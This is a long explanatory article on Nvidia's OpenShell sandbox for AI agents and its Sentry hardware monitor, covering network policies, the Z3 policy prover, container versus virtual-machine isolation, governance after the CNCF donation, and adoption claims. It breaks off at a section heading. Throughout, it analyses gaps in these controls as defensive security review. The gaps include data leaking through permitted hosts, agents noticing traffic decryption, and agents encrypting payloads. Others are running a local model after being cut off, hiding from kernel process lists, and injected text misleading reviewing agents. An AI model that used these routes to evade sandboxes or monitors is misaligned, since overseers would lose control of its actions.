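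6. The agent tries again, and the supervisor lets the connection through and logs it.

Readers can reproduce such a refusal with Nvidia's tutorial *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*. They ask Pi, a coding agent, to summarise example.com, which its policy doesn't list. Pi gets a connection error, and a line marked DENIED appears in the log. According to Nvidia, the log records the host, port, program and decision for every connection, whether permitted or blocked. An investigator could therefore list the servers an agent contacted, but would need the harness's records to learn why it contacted them.

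The operator doesn't have much information either. Nvidia's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* lists the host, port and program among the details shown on the screen. A request to pypi.org looks the same whether pip is trying to download a well-known package or a malicious one with a similar name.

A feature that is off by default lets the agent draft the rule it wants. According to Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor*, the agent can read the current policy and its recently refused requests, propose a rule and wait for an answer. A developer outside the sandbox approves the rule or rejects it with a reason, such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", and the agent can then propose a narrower one. Nvidia tells developers to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as background.

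### A short policy

An operator who expects the agent to need packages can write the rule in advance. The extract below is written for this example and follows the format of Nvidia's tutorial:

```yaml
endpoints:
  - host: pypi.org
    port: 443
    protocol: rest
    access: read-only
    enforcement: enforce
  - host: files.pythonhosted.org
    port: 443
    protocol: rest
    access: read-only
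    enforcement: enforce
binaries:
  - /usr/bin/python3.12
```

It lists two hosts because the Python index keeps its catalogue on one and the package files on the other, so an operator who approved only pypi.org would soon get another request. Port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The last line lets only Python use these connections, which is enough because pip is a Python program. Nvidia also supplies a ready-made profile for the index, so few operators would have to write this themselves.

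The `read-only` setting allows downloads but blocks uploads. The supervisor has to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart, so OpenShell creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox and configures the programs there to trust it. The supervisor can then decrypt a request and check it before sending it on.

The `enforcement: enforce` line is easy to forget. Without it, OpenShell defaults to audit mode, which logs a forbidden upload but lets it through. Nvidia recommends starting in audit mode to check whether the rules fit the agent's real work, then switching to enforce mode. If a team never switches, its read-only rule won't prevent writing, although OpenShell will still block hosts that aren't on the list.

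The restriction to Python is also weak, because Python runs any script the agent writes. It would stop curl, a common download tool, but not a script that makes the same request. The profile in Nvidia's tutorial is even looser, because it allows every program in certain folders under the agent's working directory. When OpenShell first sees a program, it records a digital fingerprint of the file and blocks the program if the file later changes, but this doesn't help if the agent wrote the original program.

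A rule that allows access to a whole host can permit far more than the operator intended. In the tutorial, the reader allows access to raw.githubusercontent.com so that Pi can fetch one file, and Nvidia points out that Pi can then fetch files from any project on that host. Operators can limit a rule to particular paths. One of Nvidia's example rules lets GitHub's command-line tool update the documentation of a single project and nothing else.

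The sandbox blocks some addresses even if the operator lists them as allowed. One is 169.254.169.254, where a rented cloud machine can often get credentials for the customer's account.

### Using a credential without seeing it

An agent needs a login token to upload code to GitHub, but if it can read the token, it can also leak it. OpenShell therefore gives the agent a placeholder instead. The agent puts the placeholder in its request where the token belongs, and the supervisor replaces it with the real token after checking the destination. If the agent sends the placeholder to some other server, the recipient gets a useless string.

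A provider profile ties each credential to the places where the agent may use it. Nvidia's *Providers v2* gives the example of a GitHub profile that contains both the token's name and the GitHub addresses a sandbox needs, so operators don't have to copy the same rules into every sandbox. The supervisor can't replace a placeholder in traffic it doesn't decrypt, so OpenShell won't combine a credential with an uninspected connection unless an operator makes an exception.

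Placeholders prevent the theft of a token but not its misuse. If the profile lets the agent delete repositories, the agent can do so without ever seeing the token. Placeholders also protect only the credentials that operators store in OpenShell, so if a programmer has left a password in a source file, any agent that works on the file can read it. OpenShell's upload command skips files that the project has told Git, the version-control program, to ignore. Programmers often store passwords in such files, so this probably keeps many of them out of the sandbox, but it doesn't remove passwords from the code itself.

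### What the prover can and cannot prove

Long policies are easy to misread. OpenShell's policy prover translates a policy into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make formulas true. An OpenShell developer with the user name zredlined (2026) added the first version in April. That version checked whether data could leave the sandbox and whether the agent could write where the operator meant it only to read. One prospective user wanted to run the prover automatically on every policy change.

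A later research proposal in OpenShell's code repository compares a candidate policy with a maximum that the operator has set. An action *x* consists of a program, a host, a port, a type of request, a path and a few other details. If C(*x*) means that the candidate allows the action and M(*x*) means that the maximum allows it, Z3 has to decide whether this statement is true:

∃*x*: C(*x*) ∧ ¬M(*x*)

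In words, the candidate allows at least one action that the maximum does not. If Z3 shows that no such action exists, the candidate stays within the maximum. Otherwise, Z3 returns an example of such an action.

In a demonstration by OpenShell's developers, the maximum policy lets an agent read the bug reports of one Nvidia project on GitHub, while the candidate policy lets it read everything under Nvidia's name there. Z3 returns a request for `/repos/NVIDIA/`, which only the candidate allows. In the package example, if the proposal changes `read-only` to `read-write`, Z3 should return an upload to pypi.org. A reviewer can judge a concrete request much faster than they can compare two long policy files.

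A proof covers every request that the formulas can describe, while a test tries only a sample. The proof is less reliable if the formulas leave something out. A June 2026 draft of OpenShell's prover didn't yet cover ranges of internet addresses, the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools) or rules that forbid specific actions, though later versions may cover more.

The formulas must also match what the software does. *SymCert*, a paper from Amazon, provides building blocks for proving that an analysis agrees with the rules of Cedar, the policy language that Amazon offers to the Alliance. Developers write these proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Such a proof still wouldn't reveal a bug in the part of the supervisor that handles network traffic.

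A prover also cannot decide whether a policy is wise. A design proposal in OpenShell's repository leaves that judgement to people, reviewing agents and company rules. A write request to GitHub may be normal for an agent that publishes new releases but suspicious for one that should only read code. The prover would report that the agent's program gains write access to GitHub, without rating the danger.

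The same proposal would let the gateway approve some of an agent's requests automatically. The operator has to switch this on for the sandbox, and the prover must find none of these four changes:

- The agent could reach the special addresses from which cloud machines obtain credentials.
- A program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect could reach a host where a credential is in use.
- A program could use a credential on a host or port that it couldn't reach before.
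- A program that already uses a credential on a host could make a new type of request there, such as a write.

According to zredlined, automatic approval takes about a second.

Three of these changes involve credentials, and the fourth involves a narrow set of addresses. Letting an agent contact an ordinary server without a credential therefore doesn't appear to count as a finding. This is convenient when an agent needs pypi.org, but an agent with confidential source code in its sandbox could get access to a stranger's server in the same way. The earlier check for data leaving the sandbox might catch this, and the finished feature may differ from the proposal. Operators should test this case before turning on automatic approval.

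### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

All these rules rely on the agent being unable to break out of the sandbox into the machine underneath. How hard it is to break out depends on what separates the sandbox from that machine.

A container gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the host machine's kernel. It starts quickly and adds little overhead. However, an agent that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel may take over the host and every other container on it.

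Google's gVisor adds a layer between the agent and the host's kernel. It is a user-space kernel, which does much of a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the agent's requests itself and passes relatively few to the host's kernel, so an attacker has to get through gVisor first. The extra layer slows down programs that make many small requests, such as an installer that unpacks thousands of files.

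A virtual machine runs its own kernel and is isolated from the host by the processor's hardware. Amazon's Firecracker is a minimal program for running small virtual machines, and Kata Containers puts containers inside such machines so that ordinary container tools can manage them. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to escape the machine to reach the host. However, each virtual machine needs extra memory and usually takes longer to start than a container.

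| Isolation | Which kernel the agent uses | What an escape requires | Main cost | Offered by OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container software | Little | Yes, through Docker, Podman or Kubernetes |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor's own | A flaw in gVisor, then usually one in the host | Slower file and system operations | Not listed |
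| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | The machine's own | Usually a flaw in the inner kernel and one in the virtual-machine software | Memory and start-up time | Yes, as MicroVM, but neither product is listed |

Operators can choose between containers and a small virtual machine that Nvidia calls MicroVM. On Linux, MicroVM uses KVM, the kernel's support for virtual machines, or the program QEMU if the agent needs a graphics processor (GPU). On a Mac, it uses Apple's equivalent of KVM. Unless the operator names an option, the packaged gateway picks one that is available, so a company that wants the stronger isolation of MicroVM should specify it. Running OpenShell's containers under gVisor might not work, because OpenShell won't start without a recent version of Landlock, which gVisor would have to provide. Nvidia has experience with Kata, which its *Release Notes* list as a component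 of a separate product for running AI on protected hardware.

Landlock and seccomp restrictions stay attached to a process after it escapes from its container. But the host's kernel enforces them, so an agent that gained control of that kernel could switch them off. Nvidia's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that an agent can't get around them by escaping. Nvidia's later security guide recommends a Kubernetes setting that leaves an escaped agent with only the rights of an ordinary user on the host. The setting is off by default, and Nvidia hasn't verified that it works with its GPU software.

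Kubernetes also needs care with the network, because it relies on network rules that some clusters don't enforce. Docker removes the container's network connection, and the virtual machine never has one. On a cluster that doesn't enforce the rules, OpenShell's runtime would still redirect the agent's connections to the supervisor, but the independent barrier that backs it up would be missing.

Nvidia's list of these options includes system requirements but no measured slowdowns, so a company has to time its own jobs. The slowdown may be modest, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for its model. If a one-hour job consists of 50 minutes of waiting and 10 minutes of local work, a sandbox that doubled the time for local work would make the job about 17% longer. Start-up time matters more for a service that opens a new sandbox for every short question.

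### Harm within the rules

An agent can follow its policy and still do damage. It can delete everything in its working directory, because it needs permission to write there. It can also add a security flaw to code that the company using it later releases. If the agent installs a malicious package, OpenShell confines the package's code, but that code can still do anything the agent is allowed to do.

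Nvidia warns that data could leak through any permitted host. A read-only rule doesn't prevent this, because a web address can contain data. If an agent requests a page whose address includes a stolen password, the site's owner receives the password. The operators of the Python package index are unlikely to misuse such data, but an attacker could collect it on a host where anyone can run a server.

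A person's approval helps only if the person reads the request. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a YOLO mode that skips approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says the mode made commands fast but was too blunt to be the only good option for everyday use. The mode's existence suggests that some users prefer the risk to the interruption. Others probably keep the prompts but approve them out of habit, and those approvals would look the same in OpenShell's log as careful ones. A careless approval also remains in effect after the sandbox restarts, because the approved host stays in that sandbox's policy.

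OpenClaw is testing a mode that sends low-risk requests to automatic review. OpenAI offers something similar for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review*, a reviewing agent takes the user's place when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox's limits. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. Repeated prompts don't make a reviewing agent less attentive, as they can a user, but text that misled the coding agent may also mislead the reviewer. OpenShell's developers suggest basing such reviews on the prover's findings, which the coding agent can't reword.

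Operators can also reduce the number of prompts by including the package index and other routine hosts in the policy. People are then more likely to notice a request for an unfamiliar host.

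## How is the sandbox code shared, and who controls it?

On 10 November 2026 Nvidia donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines. The Linux Foundation had taken over the Alliance in September, but that didn't include any of OpenShell's code. The donation affects who makes decisions about OpenShell more than it affects what other companies may do with the code, because Nvidia had already published it under an open licence.

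### What the licence allows

Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, listed OpenShell under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2026, days after the launch. This licence lets anyone run, change and sell the software without paying. A server maker could build OpenShell into a commercial product without publishing its changes, but it would have to include the licence and the existing copyright notices, and mark the files it had changed.

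Under the licence, everyone who contributes code also lets users use any of the contributor's patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. A rival chip maker can therefore adapt OpenShell to its own processors without fearing a patent claim from Nvidia over the code Nvidia wrote. The chip maker loses this protection if it sues anyone for patent infringement over OpenShell.

OpenShell's licence provides no warranty. If an agent escaped from OpenShell and deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would normally have no claim against the programmers under the licence.

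Apache 2.0 doesn't grant the right to use the project's name, except to describe where the code came from. It also doesn't oblige the maintainers, who look after the code, to accept anyone's changes or work on the features users want. A company that disagrees with them can start a separate version, called a fork, under another name. But it would have to copy over every later security fix itself, which is a serious burden for software that changes as quickly as OpenShell. OpenShell had 371 forks on GitHub by 25 March, nine days after the launch, though most forks on GitHub are copies that programmers make to propose a change.

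Even a company that never changes the code benefits from access to it. Nvidia points out that compliance teams can read the enforcement code and the default policy, so a bank can check for itself what OpenShell blocks. The bank still needs the maintainers' agreement to get a weakness fixed in the official version.

### What Nvidia gave away

OpenShell joined the CNCF Sandbox, a membership level unrelated to agent sandboxes. CNCF (2026) describes projects at this level as experimental and "not yet widely tested in production". The incubating and graduated levels are above it. Entry is not especially exclusive, since CNCF counted 231 projects in its whole portfolio after OpenShell and others joined.

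According to CNCF's *Sandbox Projects*, every project at this level must follow the foundation's policies on legal matters, conduct and intellectual property. Applicants also agree to hand over their trademarks and accounts, as Shipwright, another open-source project, did in its application. OpenShell's application presumably included the same promise. If so, the foundation now controls the name, and Nvidia would need its consent to sell an incompatible version as OpenShell.

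*NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) links to a new GitHub account for OpenShell, separate from Nvidia's own. Barkley, writing for Nvidia, says the project will be "governed by the organizations building it into their products". This would give influence to firms such as SAP, whose engineers work on the code, but not necessarily to a hospital that only runs it.

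The donation covers OpenShell but not the rest of the Platform. Nvidia still owns Sentry and decides which hardware it needs. In its 1 December announcement, Nvidia describes OpenShell as part of the Platform and hosted by CNCF.

Nvidia has some influence over that host. Cloud Native Now's *NVIDIA Is Putting Real Skin in the Open AI Game* reports that Nvidia joined CNCF's governing board and committed $4 million to help projects test their software on real graphics processors. But as with other Linux Foundation projects, a board seat doesn't give a company authority over the code. The seat probably matters less for control of OpenShell than employing the people who approve changes.

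Nvidia had already donated a driver in March that allocates graphics processors to programs on Kubernetes. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) explains that ownership passed to the Kubernetes community, so developers outside Nvidia could influence the driver without going through a single vendor. OpenShell may take much longer to find outside maintainers, because it is a young project built by Nvidia's staff, while Kubernetes already had experienced maintainers from many companies.

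The project could also suffer if Nvidia lost interest. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* reports that Huang, a prominent supporter of open source, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, two days after the donation. Amanda Brock, who runs the open-source advocacy group OpenUK, told ITPro that Nvidia and other companies need to keep funding the software they benefit from. If Nvidia moved its engineers to other work, CNCF could keep the code and the name available, but other companies would have to supply engineers.

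### Who approves a change

In March the repository had no governance document or list of maintainers, according to Ecosyste.ms. It did have a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns reviewers to each part of the code. It also required a certificate of origin, in which contributors confirm they have the right to submit their work.

An AI agent called gator does much of the screening. Its instructions, which appear in Tessl's *Gator Gate*, give maintainer authority to members of an Nvidia GitHub team called openshell-maintainers, reviewers listed in the CODEOWNERS file, and anyone with permission to write to the repository. Nvidia chose its team's members, but an outsider could qualify in either of the other two ways. The instructions use the repository's old address under Nvidia's name, so they may predate the donation.

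Suppose a programmer at a small security firm wants OpenShell to support a new way of storing passwords:

1. The programmer submits the code as a pull request. Gator checks whether it fits the project and may ask for a clearer reason or a link to the roadmap.
2. Gator reviews the code and posts its findings. If it has asked for clarification and gets none within 48 business hours, it can close the request.
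3. Once the programmer has dealt with the findings, gator follows the automated tests.
4. If the tests pass, gator labels the request as ready for a maintainer's approval.
5. A maintainer approves it, and somebody with the necessary rights decides whether to merge it.

The programmer can dispute gator's findings, but can't overrule a change that a maintainer requires. A maintainer can dismiss a finding as invalid, and gator must then drop it unless later code brings the problem back.

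By default, gator ignores comments from third parties unless the author or a maintainer has explicitly endorsed the specific point. This makes it harder for a stranger to manipulate gator by hiding instructions in a comment, but a good warning from an outside researcher also doesn't affect gator's review until the author or a maintainer endorses it.

How much of the code comes from outside Nvidia is unknown. Barkley reports "tens of thousands of contributions" in less than a year but doesn't separate those by Nvidia's staff from the rest. A Russian news report, *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026), gives a lower figure of more than 10,000 code changes. Even 20,000 contributions between the launch in March and the donation would average more than 80 a day, so Barkley's total probably includes comments and bug reports, or a lot of AI-written code.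 The public commit history would allow a better estimate of the outside share, although programmers don't always list their employer.

The number of people outside Nvidia who can merge code would be a better measure of control than the number of contributions, because a company can write a fifth of the code and still have no say if Nvidia's staff make every final decision.

### Embedding, connecting and packaging

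Some firms depend on OpenShell far more than others. SAP is embedding it in the SAP Business AI Platform, according to daily.dev. Joule Studio, SAP's tool for building agents, gets NemoClaw, Nvidia's blueprint for autonomous agents. *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026) describes NemoClaw as an open-source bundle of OpenShell and Nvidia's Nemotron models. If the maintainers changed OpenShell's policy format, SAP might have to rewrite part of its platform, so it has a strong reason to have engineers on the project.

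Other firms connect an existing product to OpenShell, as Salesforce did with its Slack approvals. IBM has linked OpenShell to its identity software and to HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. These firms can leave OpenShell more easily than SAP can, since Slack could send the same approval request for another sandbox. Nvidia said in December that new open-source additions would make such extensions easier to build, including those that customise which models and tools an agent may use.

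Operating-system companies package OpenShell so that customers can install and update it like their other software. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, distributes it as a snap, a package that runs with its own restrictions. Canonical's founder, Mark Shuttleworth, recommends snaps in *Securing AI agent workflows on Ubuntu with the new NVIDIA OpenShell snap* for their fast updates and the control they give businesses. Red Hat and SUSE are also building OpenShell into their systems. The licence lets individuals package it too, and MyNixOS lists a package with a single maintainer for Nix, a community software collection. Packagers have no vote on OpenShell's design, but how quickly they update their packages affects how soon users get security fixes.

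Ashley asked in March whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch. Since the donation it has been more than one company's product, but it isn't yet a standard in the usual sense. Such a standard would require independent programs that read the same policies and enforce them the same way. A company that leaves OpenShell now would probably have to rewrite its policies.

### The other contributed tools

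OpenShell doesn't cover every part of an agent's security, and Alliance members offer tools for some of the rest. A company building an agent to handle customer refunds might download a model in Hugging Face's Safetensors format, to avoid hidden code. It could then attack the model with Garak, an Nvidia tool that sends hostile prompts and records which ones succeed. It could try Nvidia's NOOA for the harness, but NOOA is research code, so the company would need to do its own extensive testing before letting it handle real payments.

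Once the agent is working, the company has to decide what it may do inside business applications. A rule in Amazon's Cedar language could allow refunds of up to $100 and require a person's approval for larger ones. OpenShell can allow or block the agent's connection to the payment service, but it isn't designed to check whether a refund is reasonable. Cross App Access, a login method from Okta, lets the company control which applications the agent may connect to through its identity system, so employees don't have to grant access one application at a time.

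These tools have different owners, and the company would have to keep their rules consistent. If it used Okta to revoke the agent's access to the payment service but forgot to update OpenShell, the sandbox would still allow the connection, although the agent should no longer be able to log in.

### Who controls the alternatives

Companies can choose other open sandboxes, though several of them do only part of what OpenShell does.

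| Project | Who decides | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Its maintainers, under CNCF's policies since November 2026 | Enforces policies on agents' files, programs and connections |
| Agent Substrate | A project led by Google, also in the CNCF Sandbox | Saves an agent's environment between tasks and frees the machine |
| Kubernetes agent-sandbox | A working community within the Kubernetes project | Creates and manages isolated environments on a Kubernetes cluster |
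| gVisor | A council of all its active maintainers | Separates programs from the host's kernel |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Anthropic | Restricts a program's files and network access, often on a developer's own computer |

gVisor has clear rules on how outsiders gain authority. Candidates must show a sustained commitment, typically by contributing and reviewing code for at least six months. They then join the council that governs the project. Google's engineers started gVisor, and such rules don't guarantee that the council will include many people from other companies. But they tell a programmer at a rival firm what to do to get a vote, which OpenShell's repository didn't do in March.

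The Kubernetes agent-sandbox project began inside a community with established procedures, so no single AI company has to hand over control of it. Anthropic keeps control of its own runtime. This matters less to a developer, who can replace such a small tool in an afternoon, than it would to a bank with thousands of agents and policies.

Some of these projects complement one another. Barkley reports that Nvidia and Google are working to combine OpenShell with Agent Substrate, so that a company could pause an idle agent and resume it later under the same controls. The two companies are collaborating through open code, although Google is not on Nvidia's membership lists. Anthropic also offers customers OpenShell while maintaining its own runtime.

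### Does anyone run it in production?

Most published claims about OpenShell describe something less than production use. In production, agents would do a company's real work inside OpenShell, and a failure could harm customers or interrupt business.

Claims about OpenShell's adoption have become stronger over the year. At the launch in March, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Adobe "will adopt" a toolkit that included OpenShell, and that Google, Microsoft and others were making their security tools compatible with it. In November Barkley wrote that hundreds of organisations had used OpenShell, although the Russian report put the figure at more than 100. On 1 December Nvidia announced that companies including CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Palantir, Perplexity and ServiceNow had adopted it.

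CrowdStrike's own announcements suggest that "adopted" is too strong a word for CrowdStrike. In October CrowdStrike (2026) was still integrating its agent-monitoring product, Falcon Guardian, with OpenShell. On the day Nvidia named it as an adopter, CrowdStrike wrote that the collaboration "will extend" Falcon Guardian so that security staff can shut down agents inside OpenShell. It also planned to add automatic policy changes and a sensor inside the sandbox. CrowdStrike is developing all of this for customers. It may also use OpenShell for its own agents, but it doesn't say so in its announcement.

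| Firm | Reported activity | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Embedding OpenShell in its AI platform and helping to write it | A large engineering commitment |
| IBM | Connecting it to identity and password software | A product integration |
| Databricks | Launching an example workflow | Something customers can copy |
| Anthropic | Offering it with self-hosted Claude Managed Agents | An option for business customers |
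| CrowdStrike | Building controls for it, several of them still planned | Product development |
| BBVA and Santander | Exploring it | Interest from two large banks |

The last row concerns the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which Nvidia announced on 21 October and which combines OpenShell with Nvidia's processors and Sentry. Nvidia lists OpenAI, Google Cloud and Meta among the companies "working with" the design, though none of them is an Alliance member or a named Platform partner. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026), customers can run agents from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the design, and can run the design itself on Google's cloud, which may be what "working with" means. Neither arrangement shows that these companies use OpenShell to confine their own agents.

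IT-Online also reports that Nvidia is working with model developers on using OpenShell in advanced model research. Such research would be closer to the setting of the July breach than a customer's office software is, but the report doesn't name the developers or describe any results.

In the December announcement, Nvidia also claims that Cisco, EY, IBM and others are using OpenShell to secure agent deployments for American organisations. This comes closest to a claim of production use, and some of it may well be true. But "using OpenShell" could also describe a consultancy running it in a client's trial, or a firm leaving its rules in audit mode instead of enforcing them. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know how many agents each firm runs, what systems they can reach and whether OpenShell blocks prohibited actions.

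Promotion to CNCF's incubating level would be better evidence of production use than a longer list of adopters. CNCF describes that level as for projects that at least a small number of users already run successfully in production. OpenShell's place in the CNCF Sandbox doesn't rule out such use, because new projects often start there.

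## What does monitoring from separate hardware add?

OpenShell's supervisor enforces an agent's network rules from outside the sandbox, but in a simple installation it runs on the same server as the agent. An agent that escaped the sandbox and took control of the server's kernel could stop the supervisor, rewrite its rules or delete its logs. Ordinary security software has the same weakness. A virus scanner relies on the operating system to start it, show it files and deliver its alerts, so an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off or feed it false information. In a post of 31 May 2026, Nvidia gives this as a reason to move security work to a separate processor, which can keep running after an intruder takes over the server.

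Sentry applies this idea to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes it as an optional layer of the Platform, so a company can use OpenShell without it.

### A second computer inside the server

A data processing unit (DPU) is a processor on a server's network card, with its own memory and operating system. It takes over networking, storage and security work from the server's main processor. Nvidia sells its DPUs under the name BlueField and supplies programming tools and services for them called DOCA.

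In the reference design, agents run on Nvidia's Vera processors, and a BlueField-4 sits on each server's only path to the AI model (Nvidia, 2026). This is a good place for a checkpoint because an agent calls its model before nearly every step. A monitor that reads both the requests and the replies can follow the agent's work without relying on the agent's own reports.

A company could get part of this benefit without a DPU by sending all model traffic through a second, locked-down server. An agent that took over the first server still couldn't reach the monitor on the second. But a DPU can also read the memory of the server it sits in, and it is harder to bypass.

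A large AI server has several network cards, so an agent that controlled the operating system might bypass the DPU by reconfiguring another card and sending its traffic through that one. To prevent this, Nvidia's BlueField Astra connects the server's other high-speed cards directly to the DPU. Nvidia says the DPU can then program and monitor those cards without the main processor, and that software on the server can't tamper with the settings.

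### From request to quarantine

Suppose a coding agent has just read a file of customer records and is about to send its contents to the model with the question of what to do next. Nvidia's descriptions suggest this sequence:

1. The request leaves the sandbox through OpenShell's supervisor and reaches the BlueField-4.
2. DOCA Tower, a gateway that Nvidia built on the open-source proxy Envoy, intercepts the request and decrypts it.
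3. Another component, DOCA Argus, reads parts of the server's memory to find out which program sent the request and whether that program is an approved version.
4. Tower compares the request with the operator's rules, which might forbid customer records in prompts. A specialised AI model may also judge whether the agent is drifting from its task.
5. If the request passes, Tower forwards it and later inspects the model's reply in the same way.
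6. Sentry keeps a record on the BlueField-4, where the agent can't edit it, and can send a copy to the company's security staff.
7. If the request breaks a rule, Sentry blocks it or cuts the agent's connections.

The details about decryption, program versions and the judging model come from an AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's post, and Nvidia tells readers to verify that summary. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German report, gives a similar account of the rules, the judging model and the blocking.

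Quarantine mainly means cutting the agent off. Blocking access to its model is enough to stop it from choosing another action, but a script it has already started may keep running on the server and deleting files until somebody stops the process. In its September press release, Nvidia claims that Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent but doesn't explain how Sentry stops a running program. OpenShell could do this by shutting down the sandbox, unless the agent has already taken control of the server.

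The design also assumes that the agent has only one model available. Some small open-weight models run on an ordinary processor. If an agent downloaded one and ran it inside its sandbox, it could continue after Sentry cut off its original model, though probably much less competently. Operators can reduce this risk by blocking downloads of model files.

### Reading the server's memory

Argus reads small pieces of the server's memory directly, with no program installed on the server. It identifies the version of the Linux kernel and uses a matching map to find the kernel's lists of running programs and open connections. It can report, for example, a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the machine. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) explains that such a report includes the addresses at both ends and the amount of data transferred.

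Argus can also compute a digital fingerprint of each program and compare it with a list of what should be running. This suits a service that does the same job all day. A coding agent writes new programs as part of its work, so its operator would get repeated alerts about harmless programs unless the rules allowed for new ones.

Nvidia probably overstates its case when it claims that detection remains intact even if the operating system is compromised. The DPU would keep working, but Argus reads data structures that the server's kernel maintains, and an intruder who controls the kernel can alter them. Malicious software has long hidden by removing itself from the kernel's list of running programs. Argus may catch some of these tricks by comparing several parts of memory.

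Argus reports what it finds but does not block anything itself. Lockwood, who writes about data-centre hardware, contrasts it with DOCA Flow, which can block network traffic, and DOCA Vault, which can block access to files. Vault works with storage on the network. The BlueField DPU presents that storage to the server as a local disk, so every request to open, read or write a file passes through it. Vault uses Argus to identify the program making each request, and can let a training job read a dataset but deny an agent access to it.

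### Encrypted traffic and outside models

Tower reads encrypted traffic much as OpenShell's supervisor does, so programs in the sandbox have to trust Tower's certificate, the digital document that identifies the other end of a connection. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and won't connect through Tower. The operator has to ban them or let their traffic through unread. If the traffic goes unread, Sentry can detect only its destination and the amount of data, but Flow can still block forbidden destinations because a firewall doesn't need to read a message to check its address. An agent could also encrypt data itself before putting it in a request. Tower would then find only meaningless characters, which a cautious operator could treat as suspicious.

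Decryption also weakens Nvidia's claim that Sentry runs "beyond the agent's reach and knowledge". Any program can check who issued the certificate it receives, so a capable agent could work out that something is reading its traffic. Operators can't count on Sentry staying secret, so its protection has to come from being out of the agent's reach.

If a company rents its model from an outside provider, the requests still leave through the BlueField-4, and Tower can read them and the model's answers, but not what happens on the provider's servers. This limits the inspection of an agent's reasoning, which HotHardware lists among Sentry's functions. Providers of closed models often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so Sentry would have less to inspect than if the company ran an open-weight model itself. The Platform's design principles include giving agents more authority when their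 reasoning is more visible, according to the AI-generated summary of a September post by Nvidia (2026). An operator who followed this principle strictly would give an agent on a closed model fewer permissions.

Sentry can monitor even less if the whole agent loop runs elsewhere, as it can with Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. The customer's BlueField can then monitor the commands that reach the sandbox and the connections that leave it, but not the exchange between the agent and its model, which happens on other servers. For such a service, controlling what the sandbox can reach matters more than controlling the path to the model.

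Some traffic within a data centre also avoids the DPU. WWT, a reseller of this equipment, says that graphics processors in one rack exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections without crossing a DPU. Some training traffic between racks uses separate network cards too, although Argus still collects information about it. Agents don't normally send messages over these links, so this gap matters more for monitoring model training than for monitoring a coding agent. Two sandboxes on the same server could be a more serious problem. If they could communicate through the server's memory or disk, the messages might never reach the network card, and only Argus might detect them.

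### The operator's rules

Nvidia supplies the software that enforces the rules, but the company running the agents decides what they may do, as Hardwareluxx points out. The AI-generated summary of Nvidia's October post mentions rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program (not an AI agent) that checks whether a request is allowed. A rule can depend on both the program making the request and its destination.

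An operator may therefore have to keep two sets of rules consistent, one for OpenShell and one for Sentry. If Sentry's rules are looser, an agent that escapes OpenShell can do things that OpenShell's rules forbid but Sentry's allow. If they are stricter, Sentry will interrupt work that OpenShell allows. Generating both sets from one source would be simplest, but a mistake in the source would then appear in both, and separate hardware, which protects the monitor from the agent, would not correct it.

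Fixed rules also miss harmful actions that look like normal work. The judging models might catch these, but their errors could disrupt legitimate work. If 50 agents each made 1,000 model requests a day and the judging model wrongly judged one request in 10,000 to be harmful, it would interrupt about five legitimate requests every day. If each interruption ended a job that had been running for hours, operators would soon set Sentry to raise an alert instead of cutting the agent off. Hardwareluxx leaves open whether Sentry can reliably recognise unwanted behaviour, and nobody can settle that without published error rates.

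### Containment in milliseconds

According to Nvidia's press release, Sentry quarantines an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundaries. Nvidia doesn't say in the release whether it measures this time from the agent's action or from when Sentry detects the violation, and it gives no test conditions. HotHardware noted at the launch that there were few details about what the claim meant.

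The figure is plausible for a simple rule, since a network processor can compare an address with a list and drop the traffic in far less than a millisecond. It is less plausible for a violation that takes judgement to detect, because an AI model may need tens or hundreds of milliseconds to read a long request. Nvidia's other performance figures don't show how quickly Sentry reacts. Nvidia claims that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other software that monitors a machine without installing a program on it, but doesn't give the baseline speed. It also claims that BlueField-4 enforces network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits per second, which measures how much data passes through.

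It matters more whether the check happens before or after the request goes out. According to the October summary, the judging models can work inline, where the request is held until the check finishes, or out of band, where it continues during the check. A stolen password fits in a single network packet, so if Sentry cut the connection five milliseconds after that packet left, it would be too late. An inline check could stop the packet even if it took half a second. Inline checks delay every request, but this probably matters little for an agent that already waits several seconds for each answer from its model. Quick quarantine after the event is more useful against attacks that take many steps or move a lot of data.

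### How a machine proves what it is running

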